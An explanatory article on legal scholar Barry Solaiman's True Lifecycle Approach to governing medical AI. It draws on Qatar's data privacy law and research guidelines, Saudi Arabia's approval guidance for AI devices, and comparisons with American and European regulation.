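# Barry Solaiman on AI governance and health technology law in the Gulf states

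## Who Barry Solaiman is and what he proposes for the Gulf

Barry Solaiman is a legal scholar in Doha, Qatar, who studies how states regulate artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine. He focuses mainly on Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which belong to the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), a six-state union that also includes Bahrain, Kuwait and Oman. He argues that each of the three states has regulated a different part of the life of a medical AI system, and that their rules combined would do more for patients than the American or European frameworks do. He calls the combined system the True Lifecycle Approach (TLA).

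Solaiman grew up in northeast England and wrote his doctorate in law at Cambridge on lobbying and campaign finance. In 2017 he moved to Doha to help build the law school of Hamad Bin Khalifa University (HBKU), where he became associate dean. According to BMJ Future Health's *The world can learn from Qatar* (2026), he has since left and is now an adjunct lecturer at Northwestern University in Qatar and an affiliate of Harvard Medical School's Center for Bioethics. He also sits on a World Health Organization (WHO) working group on regulating AI in health. In February 2026 The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper, still described him as an adjunct assistant professor of medical ethics at Weill Cornell Medicine–Qatar.

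Hamad Bin Khalifa University lists Solaiman as lead investigator on a grant, running from June 2021 to June 2024, to develop a regulatory framework for medical AI in Qatar and the Middle East. The project produced the Qatari research guidelines that he later presented as a model for other countries, so he was partly assessing his own work when he praised them.

His best-known book is the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* (July 2024), which he edited with I. Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School. He wrote its chapter on the Gulf, *Regulating AI in health in the Middle East* (2024), with Ayesha Bashir and Fama Dieng. They argue that Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE have been among the world leaders in governing AI in health. They found that the UAE had the most developed rules on using AI in health care, and that Saudi Arabia had guidance on AI-based medical devices. All three countries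 had data protection laws, of which Qatar's was the oldest, but the laws differed on when health data may cross a border. The TLA grew out of these differences between the three countries.

### From AI to law

Solaiman's work on the Gulf draws on a general account of how law adapts to AI, which he set out in *From 'AI to Law' in Healthcare* (2023). The account has four steps. First, hospitals start using AI, which raises problems that older devices did not. Second, lawyers try to apply existing law, mainly tort law (the law of civil wrongs, including medical negligence), and find that it only partly fits. Third, governments and bodies such as the WHO fill the gap with soft law, meaning guidelines, principles and strategies that are not legally binding. Fourth, consultations on these eventually lead to hard law, which is binding and carries penalties. His example of the fourth step was the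 European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal.

Solaiman had described the same pattern in Qatar a few months earlier, in a talk on 26 April 2023 titled *Developing a Legal Framework for AI in Qatar and Beyond*. Qatari law already set a standard of care (the level of skill and caution expected of a clinician), required informed consent and regulated data processing, but he found these rules "piecemeal and untargeted" when applied to AI. HBKU researchers and the Ministry of Public Health were therefore drafting soft-law guidelines as an interim measure. He ended by calling for thought about a comprehensive framework that would build on such initiatives and apply across sectors. The TLA does only part of this, since it covers three countries but is limited to health care.

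The four steps describe Europe well but are weaker as a forecast for the Gulf, because the account does not specify how long the third step lasts or what would make a government move on from it.

### Why medical AI strains existing law

Medical device rules were developed for locked algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input. An adaptive algorithm can change with new data, so the test results on which a regulator approved it may no longer describe the product in use a year later. Solaiman (December 2025) adds in *From Bench to Bedside*, his fullest statement of the TLA, that such algorithms can drift even when the manufacturer makes no deliberate change.

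*Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI* uses "learning" for software that changes through planned updates, recalibration or drift, and explicitly excludes live learning during treatment. In many fields of medicine, a patient's true outcome becomes known only much later, so the software has nothing to learn from during treatment. A regulator can review a planned update before it is released. Drift is harder to regulate, and it affects locked algorithms as well as adaptive ones, because even a locked algorithm loses accuracy when a hospital changes its scanners or begins to see different patients.

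AI also complicates informed consent. A patient must understand the relevant information about a treatment and agree to it freely, so the clinician must be able to explain the recommendation. Clinicians often cannot explain the output of a large neural network, which is known as the black box problem. Solaiman adds that an AI system may generate false evidence for its advice, and that a patient who relies on that evidence has not given proper consent. This second problem applies much less to systems that mark suspicious areas on scans than to those that generate text.

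Solaiman argues that in an ordinary dispute over consent a court can ask the doctor why she recommended the treatment, whereas even computer scientists can struggle to explain why a model produced a given result. This answers the objection that medicine has always involved some opacity, since doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands. His answer is strongest where the doctor simply followed the software. It is weaker where she formed her own view and used the software as a check, because the court can still question her.

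In most health systems today, doctors and the hospitals that employ them are liable for missed diagnoses. Solaiman told BMJ Future Health that this will not last if employers require doctors to use AI or if AI comes to set the standard of care. Courts would then have to decide whether a doctor who overrides a more accurate machine is negligent. American law has a "learned intermediary" rule, under which a manufacturer meets its duty to warn the patient by warning the prescribing doctor. This rule is based on the assumption that the doctor understands the product. Manufacturers' trade secrets may also prevent patients from seeing how an algorithm reached its result, and the EU's highest court has held that judges may have to weigh access to this kind of information against trade secrecy.

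### National strategies and their critics

Gulf governments first addressed AI through national strategies, all of them soft law. The UAE's National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031 dates from 2018, Qatar's National AI Strategy from 2019 and Saudi Arabia's National Strategy for Data and Artificial Intelligence from 2020. They focus mainly on the economy. The UAE hopes AI will bring up to $91 billion in extra growth, and Saudi Arabia has committed $20 billion to AI investment by 2030, with health care among the chosen sectors. *The strategic trajectory of artificial intelligence in Qatar's healthcare sector* (2026) lists the six pillars of Qatar's strategy: education and talent, data access, employment, business opportunities, key sectors, and ethics and public policy. In 2021 Qatar also created an AI Committee to oversee the use of AI across all sectors.

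In *AI Governance in the GCC States*, Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens (2025) compared the AI strategies of all six members, along with privacy laws and policy statements up to January 2025. They call the regional pattern "soft regulation" and warn of "ethicswashing", in which a government claims high principles but does little to enforce them. All six states have taken part in UNESCO's non-binding recommendation on AI ethics, but none has joined the Council of Europe's binding AI treaty. The researchers' coding found that every strategy mentions privacy, but only those of the UAE, Bahrain and Oman mention human oversight and control. Qatar's also omits fairness and transparency, which both matter a good deal in a hospital.

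These findings bear on Solaiman's four steps, because he treats soft law as a stopgap and it was still growing. Albous and colleagues counted four new strategies and guidelines in the region in 2024, but only one new provision on AI in law. One exception was the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business zone with its own regulations, which adopted binding rules on personal data in AI systems in September 2023. The researchers worked mainly from national strategies and general laws, and their method could not capture informal practice. Their comparison hardly covers rules made by health regulators, which are Solaiman's main evidence. The Gulf could regulate AI in medicine more firmly than AI in general, and Solaiman's case depends on it doing so.

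It also depends on which states he looks at. His case studies cover the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar but not Bahrain, Kuwait or Oman, although the June 2025 paper in *npj Digital Medicine* that introduced the TLA presents the whole GCC as a global model. The three he chose lead the GCC in Oxford Insights' 2024 index of government readiness for AI, reproduced in CNTI's *Middle East and North Africa*. Out of 188, the UAE ranks 13th, Saudi Arabia 22nd and Qatar 32nd, followed by Oman at 45th, Bahrain at 68th and Kuwait at 77th.

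In August 2025 Oman's Ministry of Health issued *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Radiology*, which cover consent and liability. Patients must be told that AI is part of their care and agree to it beforehand. The software gives a first reading, and a radiologist validates the final report and is legally responsible for it. No data may leave the country, and the software must already have American and European approval. Solaiman expects this way of assigning responsibility to fail, and he thinks the foreign approval systems Oman relies on neglect the patient.

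### The True Lifecycle Approach

The TLA is a proposal to apply health law and medical ethics to AI at three stages: research and development, market approval, and use in practice. It covers software for diagnosis, monitoring and hospital administration. Solaiman calls it "true" because, in his view, other lifecycle frameworks cover only some of the stages. The Gulf examples for the three stages are, in order, Qatar's non-binding guidelines for researchers, Saudi Arabia's approval guidance for AI devices (MDS-G010), and Abu Dhabi's and Dubai's policies on AI in use, which carry penalties. *From Bench to Bedside* develops the idea at length. It appears in a December 2025 journal issue, and Cambridge University Press published it online on 17 February 2026.

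Solaiman bases his proposal on medical law. He argues that governments disagree about how far to regulate AI but largely agree that patients are owed respect for their choices, care that does not harm them, confidentiality and equal treatment. A framework built on those duties should therefore work across countries. He concedes that practice varies, and that in China and the Middle East the family often takes part in consent or gives it. This is a bigger problem for his proposal than he allows. If patients may refuse the use of AI in their care, each country has to decide whether the patient or the family holds that right, and agreement on the principle of autonomy does not answer that question.

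Solaiman (December 2025) then applies this standard to the existing frameworks. The WHO's 2023 guidance on regulating AI for health recommends documentation, risk management and data quality checks before and after a product goes on sale. He considers it thorough but technical, because it offers patients no route to redress and does not build in doctrines such as informed consent. The WHO can only advise, so it could not have created an enforceable right itself, but he criticises it for not advising governments to create one.

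The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, has a policy of overseeing them across their "total product life cycle". As part of this policy, principles that the FDA published in 2024 with its Canadian and British counterparts let a manufacturer set out in advance which changes it plans to make to a device's algorithm, how it will control them and what effect it expects, so long as the device keeps its original purpose. Solaiman calls this innovative. Draft guidance from 2025 adds recommendations on monitoring a device's safety and performance after it goes on sale.

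Solaiman is less impressed by how the FDA's system works in practice. More than 90% of the reports on AI devices in its database of faults and injuries are labelled "malfunction", which makes it hard to tell how serious the problem was. The approval process also raises doubts, because many devices reach the American market by being "substantially equivalent" to one already there. In *Regulating AI-Based Medical Devices in Saudi Arabia*, Solaiman (2024) cites a study of AI devices cleared this way between 2019 and 2021, about a third of which relied on an older device that contained no AI.

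Solaiman's deeper objection is that the FDA never connects transparency to the law of consent and gives injured patients no remedy. This is true of the FDA's guidance, but the agency does not regulate the practice of medicine, and American patients bring their claims in court under tort law. He therefore needs to show that tort law will fail these patients, and his points about the learned intermediary and unexplained recommendations support that claim better than his criticism of the FDA does.

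The EU's AI Act is binding law that sorts AI systems by risk. It places most medical devices in the high-risk class, so manufacturers must satisfy both the Act and the EU's medical device regulations. In a July 2025 article for Diplomatic Courier, Solaiman described the American and European frameworks as narrowly concerned with getting devices approved for market. That claim is too strong for the Act, since *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* describes a shift from one-time approval to continuous assurance over a system's life, and Solaiman's own longer paper acknowledges the Act's duties of risk management and post-market monitoring. The longer paper is also inconsistent about how the EU checks devices, reporting first that the procedure amounts to self-certification and then that there are too few outside bodies to carry out the assessments.

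His argument about individual rights is stronger. Under the EU's AI Act, a person affected by a high-risk system can complain to a market surveillance authority and, in some cases, ask for an explanation of a decision. Neither right gives a patient compensation or a second opinion from a human doctor. Solaiman would add a right to appeal against an AI decision and, where a human alternative exists, a right to opt out. But the EU addresses compensation through its revised product liability directive, which extends liability for defective products to software. Solaiman lists the directive among the new hard law but does not examine whether it would compensate a patient harmed by AI.

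## Qatar's data privacy law and its guidelines for health AI research

Solaiman draws the research stage of the TLA from Qatar, where the first binding law a developer of medical AI encounters is a general law on personal data. Qatar's *Law No. (13) of 2016 on Protecting Personal Data Privacy* (2016), usually called the PDPPL, applies to personal data that an organisation processes electronically or collects for electronic processing. In non-binding research guidelines written later, Solaiman's team asks researchers to record whether their work complies with this law.

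### What the law requires for health data

Under the PDPPL, an organisation normally needs a person's consent to process their data, unless the processing is necessary for a "lawful purpose". Article 16 puts health data in a category of data "with special nature", along with data about ethnic origin, religion, marital relations, criminal offences and children. Processing such data also requires the regulator's permission, so a patient's consent is not enough.

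The law left out how to obtain that permission. Al Tamimi & Company's *Qatar's Data Protection Guidelines* explains that official guidelines later set out the process, although executive regulations should have done so. According to DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Qatar*, an organisation must identify a permitted reason for using the data and a further condition, such as the patient's explicit consent. It must then assess what harm the processing could cause and how to reduce it. The regulator may also want evidence of adequate safeguards before it grants permission.

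Article 19 loosens these rules for scientific research in the public interest. Researchers do not need consent, and people lose their rights to object, to see their data and to have it erased. According to DLA Piper, this exemption should be read broadly and can cover technological development and privately funded research, which would include many companies that build medical AI. Researchers still need permission under Article 16, and Article 9 still requires them to tell people beforehand who will process their data and why. As the law is worded, a team that trains software on ten years of old scans does not need the patients' consent but must inform them. The health sector may be stricter in practice, since Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) states that organisations must obtain explicit consent before processing a patient's coded clinical data.

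Researchers can avoid the law by making the data anonymous. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) notes that the PDPPL does not define anonymisation, but that data which no longer identifies anyone falls outside it. It is hard to know when data meets that test, because the law also covers data that would identify someone once combined with other data. Qatar has few citizens, so a rare diagnosis together with an age and a nationality might identify someone.

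Outside research, patients may withdraw consent, correct their records and obtain a copy of them. The PDPPL gives them no right to an explanation or human review of an algorithm's output. A patient can complain to the regulator, which can order the organisation to remedy the problem, but the law does not provide for compensation. Qatar's binding law therefore has the same weakness that Solaiman criticises in the American and European frameworks.

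Processing health data without permission is punishable by a fine of up to 5 million riyals (about $1.4 million). A separate article limits the fine to 1 million riyals for an organisation when someone commits an offence in its name. The unofficial English translation does not make clear which limit would apply to a hospital.

### The regulator and the Qatar Financial Centre

The regulator is part of the National Cyber Security Agency and has changed its name several times. Johnson (2026), in *NCSA highlights key role of PDPPD in safeguarding privacy rights*, calls it the Personal Data Privacy Protection Department. It focused on raising awareness for years before it began publishing decisions against companies. Baker McKenzie's *Qatar* summarises three of these, from December 2024 to April 2025, against a technology company, an online retailer and a building contractor. Each company had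 to improve its data protection, and the summaries mention no fines. Chambers reported in March 2026 that there had been no widely reported enforcement in the previous two years, which overlooks these cases. None of the three involved a health body, so no published decision shows how the regulator would treat a hospital that trained AI on patient records without permission.

The 2016 law remains in force. The Peninsula reported that in September 2026 the regulator was still citing its articles to explain companies' duties. A 2025 law on publishing people's images without consent amended the cybercrime law, not the 2016 law, according to Mondaq's *Qatar Introduces New Penalties for Privacy Violations*. Qatar News Agency's *Cabinet Holds Weekly Meeting* (2026) reports that on 2 September the Cabinet approved a draft law on cloud computing, with rules on storing and disclosing digital data,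 and sent it to the Shura Council, Qatar's legislature. If passed, it could change the rules for hospitals that run AI on rented servers.

Businesses registered in the Qatar Financial Centre (QFC), a business zone with its own courts, follow the QFC's 2021 data protection regulations instead of the PDPPL. The QFC regulations have their own regulator and, unlike the PDPPL, name genetic and biometric data as sensitive. To process sensitive data, a business needs a written permit, and its application must describe the people affected, the safeguards and any country to which the data may go. A hospital in Doha that shared genetic records with an AI company in the QFC would have to deal with two regulators and two definitions of sensitive data.

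### Sending health data abroad

Article 15 of the PDPPL forbids organisations to restrict the flow of data across borders, unless the processing breaks the law or could seriously damage the data or someone's privacy. Most data protection laws instead allow data to leave the country only on certain conditions. An organisation that breaches Article 15 risks a fine of up to 1 million riyals, so in theory a hospital could be penalised for keeping data in Qatar without good reason. Chambers' 2026 guide describes transfers as generally restricted to countries with adequate protection, but Article 15 contains no such test. The description better fits the QFC, where a business needs a permit and safeguards to send data to a country without adequate protection, as Chambers explained in the 2025 edition.

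Saudi Arabia and the UAE start by restricting transfers of personal data abroad. Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law, as amended in 2023, allows transfers for listed purposes. In general, the receiving country must protect the data adequately, and the transfer must not harm national security or include more data than its purpose requires. If the country's protection is inadequate, organisations can use approved safeguards such as standard contract clauses.

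The UAE has a stricter rule specific to health data. Article 13 of its Federal Law No. 2 of 2019, on information technology in health, bars organisations from storing, processing or transferring abroad any data about health services provided in the country, unless the authorities have made an exception. A 2021 ministerial decision lists the exceptions, including scientific research.

These differences affect medical AI during both training and routine use. Developers often train a model on records from several countries, and they may rent computing power from a company abroad. Later, a hospital may send each new scan to a foreign server for analysis, and each of these is a transfer. A research exception may cover the training but not this routine use. A hospital in the UAE may therefore need to run the software inside the country, while a hospital in Qatar can more easily use a foreign service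 once it has permission to process the data.

Solaiman (December 2025) writes that a hospital that keeps all its data in one system gives attackers a single point of entry, but one that spreads its data across several countries must comply with several laws. The rules also complicate his plan to join the three countries' systems. He wants developers to correct the shortage of Middle Eastern data in medical AI, and the obvious way to do that is to pool records from across the Gulf. Under present laws, a developer could move Qatari records to Dubai more easily than Emirati records to Doha.

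### The research guidelines

Solaiman led the drafting of the *Research Guidelines for Healthcare AI Development*, which his team published in 2025. Hamad Bin Khalifa University funded the work with a grant and expected it to produce a code of practice with a few principles, detailed guidelines to accompany the code, and a process for certifying research that followed both. The team included specialists in law, health, engineering, Islamic studies and genomics, and it consulted other experts in Qatar at round tables.

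The Ministry of Public Health was an official adviser on the guidelines and took part at all the main stages. In Diplomatic Courier, Solaiman wrote that the university had created them "in partnership with" the ministry. His longer paper describes the ministry's role more modestly, which matters because advice from a ministry does not turn a university's document into government policy. That paper cites the guidelines by an identifier from ResearchGate, a website where researchers post their own work.

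The guidelines are about fifty pages long, and the checklist takes up roughly sixteen of them. They cover development, external validation (testing the system on data from elsewhere) and deployment. Researchers record how they built the model, which patients it is for, what accuracy they chose as acceptable, and any contact with the ministry or another regulator. Researchers do not have to meet every requirement.

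The principles of fairness, accountability and transparency apply throughout. The team adapted the first two to Qatar. Fairness mainly concerns the lack of Middle Eastern data in medical AI training sets. The checklist also includes questions about ethnicity, citizenship and language because much of Qatar's population comes from abroad.

The guidelines' approach to accountability draws on Islamic bioethics, which in Solaiman's account places responsibility on people, not machines. *AI and Healthcare Ethics* (2024), a report from the World Innovation Summit for Health (WISH) in Doha, discusses the same subject through the roles of God, the patient and the physician. Most secular legal systems also hold people responsible for what machines do, so drawing on Islamic bioethics probably changes the reasons for the rule more than the rule itself. This supports Solaiman's claim that other countries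 could adopt the guidelines. They would need to rewrite the questions about population more heavily, since each country has different groups missing from its data.

An invented example shows how the checklist might work. A team in Doha builds software that reads notes from an emergency department and flags patients who need urgent care. It has 50,000 past visits, of which 46,000 were conducted in Arabic or English and 4,000 in other languages, such as Nepali, Bengali and Malayalam. In the checklist, the team records that:

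- **Language:** only 8% of the visits were in other languages, and the notes from these are shorter because a relative or colleague often interpreted.
- **Ethnicity:** the hospital recorded it for fewer than half of the patients.
- **Citizenship:** Qataris account for 40% of the visits, although they are a small minority of the country's residents.

The team then tests the software separately for each language group. The software misses 15% of urgent cases in languages other than Arabic and English (60 of 400), compared with 4% in Arabic or English (184 of 4,600). The overall rate is about 5% (244 of 5,000), which seems acceptable, and without the question about language, the team might have reported only that figure. The team can now collect more data, test the software at a clinic for migrant workers, or have nurses assess patients who use other languages without the software.

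The example also shows two limits of the guidelines. Ethnic origin is sensitive under the PDPPL, so the team needs the regulator's permission to collect the data that would show whether its software is fair. Because the guidelines are voluntary, the team could record the 15% and release the software anyway.

Solaiman calls the guidelines a "strong proof of concept" and says they show that thorough governance of research is feasible in practice. The evidence for this is thin. His team built a mock website where researchers could complete the checklist, which worked technically, but never released it to the public. He does not name any project that has used the guidelines, and no hospital, funder or ethics board appears to have announced that it has adopted them. Qatar News Agency's *MOPH Discusses Ethics of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Research* (2024) reports that the ministry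 held a national workshop on the subject with Solaiman's university and others, but this was before the guidelines came out. The guidelines are detailed and experts helped to write them, but nobody has shown that they make medical AI safer or fairer.

### How the guidelines could gain force

The certification process promised in the grant is still only an idea. Ideally, Solaiman would like researchers to submit their completed checklists to a separate committee of experts, either inside the Ministry of Public Health or approved by it, which would certify the projects that complied. He also suggests several ways to make certification worthwhile.

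One is to give buyers of certified systems a defence if a patient sues. This would create demand for certificates, but it could leave an injured patient with nobody to claim against, the kind of gap Solaiman set out to close. He seems aware of the problem, because he also suggests a no-fault scheme, under which patients could receive compensation without proving negligence. The defence would be hard to justify without such a scheme. A certificate issued at the research stage is also weak evidence of how an algorithm will perform if it has changed since, or if a hospital uses it on patients it was not designed for.

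Another option is to require certification for projects that receive government money or use national health data. This looks more promising, because it doesn't affect patients' legal claims and gives researchers a strong reason to comply. However, it wouldn't cover a foreign company that trained its software elsewhere and then sold it to a hospital in Doha, since the company would need neither Qatari funding nor Qatari data. For research within the country, Article 16 of the PDPPL already requires permission to process health data and lets the minister impose extra precautions on its use, so the government could perhaps make the checklist part of that procedure without a new law.

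The main objection to certification is that it would duplicate the work of institutional review boards (IRBs), the committees that check the ethics of research on people before it starts. IRBs already consider consent, privacy and risk. Solaiman's team considered adding the checklist to IRB applications, but decided that the guidelines should complement the existing IRB process. He admits that the best way to combine the two is unresolved.

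The checklist probably duplicates less of the IRBs' work than the objection implies. IRBs mainly protect study participants, whereas many of the checklist's questions concern patients who will encounter the finished product years later. Under the American regulation that Solaiman cites for the duties of IRBs, they should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the research among its risks. Privacy and consent do overlap, and a team should not have to document them twice.

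The shortage of experts is harder to overcome. A committee would need people who understand AI, medicine, law and ethics, and Solaiman concedes that even the wealthy Gulf states struggle to find them. In poorer countries, he says, more governance could worsen existing inequalities. He replies that governments should introduce the TLA in proportion to their means and build it into existing reviews and audits instead of creating new bodies. This would reduce administration, but it is hard to reconcile with his preference for a separate committee, and an IRB judging an algorithm's training data would need the same scarce experts. A single national panel advising every IRB would need fewer experts, but it would be much like the new bodies he wants to avoid.

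## Saudi Arabia's approval rules for AI medical devices

Saudi Arabia's Medical Devices Law bars companies from selling a medical AI device there until the Saudi Food and Drug Authority (SFDA) has registered and authorised it. This requirement is binding, unlike Solaiman's checklist for researchers in Qatar. The SFDA's *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning technologies based Medical Devices* (2022), known as MDS-G010, explains what the manufacturer of an AI device must submit. Solaiman uses this guidance as his model for the approval stage of the TLA.

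Scholars disagree about the year of the SFDA's guidance, now titled *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Enabled Medical Devices* (2023). Solaiman uses the version date on the cover, 29 November 2022. However, the document's code ends in 230103, and its web page gives the date as 3 January 2023. The SFDA seems to have finished the text in November and published it in January.

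### What counts as a medical device

Whether software is a medical device depends on what its developer intends it to do, as shown by its specifications, instructions and other product information. Software intended to detect, diagnose, monitor, treat or manage a condition is a medical device. The SFDA's *Guidance on Digital Health Products* (MDS-G027, 2025) gives examples. An app that recommends insulin doses is a medical device, as is a program that transcribes a consultation and then suggests diagnoses. Billing, booking and messaging systems are not, nor are tools that look for health trends across a population.

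The TLA is meant to cover hospital administration as well, so the Saudi model covers only part of the TLA's approval stage. An AI booking system that pushed sicker patients down a waiting list could reach hospitals without SFDA review.

Companies might also try to avoid review by calling a product a wellness device, a gap that Solaiman notes in European law. MDS-G027 narrows this gap. The label must state in Arabic and English that the product has no medical purpose, and if the manufacturer knows that clinicians are using it medically, the SFDA must assess whether it is a medical device. The assessment still relies on manufacturers to report that use.

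The SFDA sorts devices into four classes, A to D, by intended use and risk. In *Regulatory Updates*, Alghuraibi (2026), the SFDA's head of device evaluation, reports 14,227 authorisation requests in 2025, covering 129,752 products, but gives no separate figure for AI.

Each application needs a technical file containing a description of the device and how the company makes it, a benefit-risk analysis, test results and a plan for monitoring the device after sale. The tests should cover foreseeable abnormal conditions, such as the software receiving data outside its specification or being connected to the wrong machine.

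### The clinical evidence

Under MDS-G010, manufacturers must provide three kinds of clinical evidence, whatever the device's risk class. For software that looks for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, the manufacturer must show a valid clinical association, meaning that the signs the software reports are medically accepted signs of the disease. Published studies or clinical guidelines can establish this. The manufacturer must also show technical validation, meaning that the software processes the photographs correctly and gives reliable results, usually on a reference set of labelled images. After technical validation, the manufacturer can attempt clinical validation, which tests whether the results are useful in caring for the software's intended patients.

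The reference images should come from several medical centres, represent the region's population and include healthy and sick patients in realistic proportions. They should not be publicly available, so that developers cannot train their software on them. Studies should compare clinicians using the software with clinicians working without it, rather than with the software alone, because the SFDA expects these devices to help clinicians, not replace them.

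The guidance also includes a scale for measures of accuracy, on which a score below 0.6 is unsuitable and a score above 0.81 is good enough. It presents the scale as an example, not a rule, which matters because one of the measures, positive predictive value, depends on how common the disease is. Positive predictive value is the share of people flagged by the software who have the disease. Suppose a screening tool catches 95% of cases and correctly clears 95% of healthy people, and 1% of the people screened have the disease. Among 10,000 people, it rightly flags 95 and wrongly flags 495, so its positive predictive value is only 0.16. A regulator that applied the scale as a rule would reject this tool, even though it might be very useful for deciding who should see a specialist.

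The SFDA has turned down AI software on grounds similar to those in the guidance. In July 2025 it announced that it had rejected a program for predicting whether an adult would develop type 2 diabetes within four years (SFDA, 2025). The program was already on sale in some European countries. According to the SFDA, the documentation of its algorithms was weak, the clinical study lacked a representative Saudi sample, and the manufacturer had no clear plan for managing risks or updating the product. The objection about the sample is consistent with MDS-G010, which says that manufacturers should validate foreign-approved devices locally.

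In September 2026, the SFDA approved programs from two Saudi start-ups that read dental X-rays and retinal images. Ajel News' *Saudi FDA approves first AI-powered medical software for dentistry and ophthalmology* (2026) reports that the companies had run clinical studies in the kingdom and committed to follow-up after sale. The announcements of these decisions give no accuracy figures, so outsiders cannot tell how high the SFDA's standard is.

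### Managing risk and change

The manufacturer must show that the device's benefits outweigh its remaining risks. MDS-G010 lists questions to ask, including whether users could detect the software's errors, whether it can learn over time and how people might misuse it. It also lists mistrust as a risk, because a doctor who doubts a correct warning may fail to act. When nobody can estimate how likely a harm is, as often happens with machine learning, the manufacturer should judge the risk by the harm's severity alone. The plan should also set out what would trigger an update and how to return to an earlier version.

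A quality management system is a manufacturer's set of documented procedures for designing, making and monitoring a product. For AI devices, the system must follow the international standard ISO 13485 and include enough records to recreate past versions of the software. These records could help an injured patient in court, since experts could run the version the hospital was using when the injury happened.

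After approval, the manufacturer must notify the SFDA within 10 days of a significant change, defined as one that could directly affect safety or effectiveness. It has 30 days if the change could affect them only indirectly. MDS-G010 refers manufacturers to the SFDA's *Guidance on MDMA –Significant and Non-Significant Changes* (2023) for help in telling the two apart. The manufacturer must test every change under its own procedures, but the notice periods in MDS-G010 start when the change occurs, so a hospital could be using an altered algorithm before the SFDA is notified.

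Manufacturers must also continuously monitor the safety and performance of devices in use. The SFDA received 183,644 reports of adverse events and complaints about all types of device in 2025, according to Alghuraibi. Companies sent 125,662 of them, health care providers 57,696 and the public only 286. AI is unlikely to increase reporting by patients, because a patient may never learn that software contributed to a wrong diagnosis.

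### A patchwork of international practice

In his 2024 article on MDS-G010, Solaiman concluded that the guidance is a patchwork of existing international practice. Its three categories of clinical evidence come from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators. Its advice on designing studies partly adapts WHO standards, and its section on risk uses American guidance on applying the general standard ISO 14971 to machine learning. Its reading list includes a South Korean guideline and an FDA discussion paper.

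He also found that the SFDA sometimes moved before the FDA. In 2022 the SFDA cited American guidance on machine learning risks that the FDA formally recognised in early 2023. The lead was a few months at most and the document was American, so the WHO material is better evidence of independence, since Solaiman found nothing equivalent in the American or South Korean guidance.

The SFDA issued guidance on devices using AI and "big data" (MDS-G53) in April 2021, although Solaiman writes that AI-specific guidance arrived in 2022. MDS-G53 covers the same subject as the South Korean guideline, which supports his account of borrowing.

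This borrowing helps foreign manufacturers because they already know the standards, but the Saudi text becomes outdated as its sources change. The IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from April, has separate sections on deployment, monitoring, real-world performance and withdrawing a system from use. Alghuraibi's March list of the guidance that the SFDA was preparing did not include a revision of MDS-G010.

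In 2024 Solaiman thought it was too early to judge how well the Saudi rules worked. By December 2025 Solaiman was writing that they go beyond other regulators' efforts. That may be true of the rules as written, but the only public evidence of their results is still a few announcements.

### The contrast with American clearance

The United States has no special route to market for AI devices. Many use the 510(k) pathway, which requires a device to be substantially equivalent to an older one, called the predicate. Solaiman's figure that a third of the devices had non-AI predicates comes from a 2023 study by Urs Muehlematter and colleagues. About 59% had a predicate that used AI, and for the rest, this was unclear. More than four-fifths of the devices were for radiology.

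Small differences can add up over several generations of devices, a process the study calls "predicate creep". In one case, a device for assessing breast abnormalities on MRI scans became the predicate for software that looked for abnormal brain tissue on CT scans, and for devices dealing with lung nodules and coronary heart disease. Each clearance may have been defensible, but the breast device's record is weak evidence of how well an algorithm finds lung nodules.

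MDS-G010 also lets a manufacturer rely on a comparable device, and Solaiman considers it unclear whether that device must use AI. He quotes the requirement to show "sufficient clinical and technical equivalence" but leaves out the end of the sentence, which requires explicit evaluation of the AI algorithm or model. A manufacturer would struggle to meet this requirement with a comparable device that has no such algorithm or model, although the guidance does not expressly rule that out.

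He also asked whether the SFDA should accept evidence that had already satisfied the FDA. The diabetes case suggests that it will not do so automatically, since the SFDA stated that European approvals do not replace compliance with Saudi requirements. Al Riyadh Daily's *SFDA Grants Marketing Authorization for AI-Powered Medical App to Measure Vital Signs* reports that in June 2026 the SFDA became the first regulator in the world to authorise an app that measures blood pressure, heart rate and oxygen saturation from a video of the face.

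### Whether the guidance binds manufacturers

Solaiman's central legal question is whether MDS-G010 is hard law. The Medical Devices Law is clearly hard law because it carries penalties. The obligation to follow MDS-REQ 1, the general requirements for authorisation, is also hard law because the SFDA (2021) issued them under articles 8 to 10 of that law. MDS-G010 contains no penalties, and Solaiman concludes that it is probably non-binding as a whole but has binding "components" where it restates the law. He counts risk management, quality management and notice of changes among these components. The advice adapted from the WHO is probably soft law, because most of it is worded as what manufacturers "should" do.

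The wording of MDS-G010 does not settle the matter, and in one place the SFDA calls the document "this Regulation". MDS-G027 mostly supports Solaiman's reading. In it, the SFDA says that manufacturers "shall comply" with MDS-REQ 1 but lists MDS-G010 among documents that "constitute guidance". However, it also describes its AI rules as "additional regulatory requirements". Solaiman asked in 2024 for a clear statement in a future version, but the SFDA has not yet provided one.

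Whether the guidance is law makes little difference to a company seeking approval, because the SFDA decides whether the evidence is good enough and a manufacturer that ignores the guidance risks a refusal. It matters more after approval, when the SFDA has no application to refuse and needs a legal duty to enforce. The SFDA can then use its general powers over devices. Saudi Gazette's *SFDA suspends medical device imports from erring international firm* (2025) describes one use of these powers. Arab News' *Saudi authority takes legal action on medical device violations* (2025) reports that the SFDA referred a business to prosecutors for selling devices for unintended purposes without its approval. The SFDA would find it much harder to penalise a company only for neglecting the WHO-based advice.

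### Users, novelty and adaptive algorithms

One of Solaiman's three further criticisms of MDS-G010 is that it never defines "user", although the user's safety and understanding are central to its tests. The regulations implementing the device law define a user as a professional, a non-professional or a patient, but other SFDA documents list patients and users separately. MDS-G010 also uses the term inconsistently. It expects AI to improve "users' performance", which must mean clinicians, but also discusses the risk a device poses to users, which makes more sense for patients. The definition affects whom a company must include in its usability studies.

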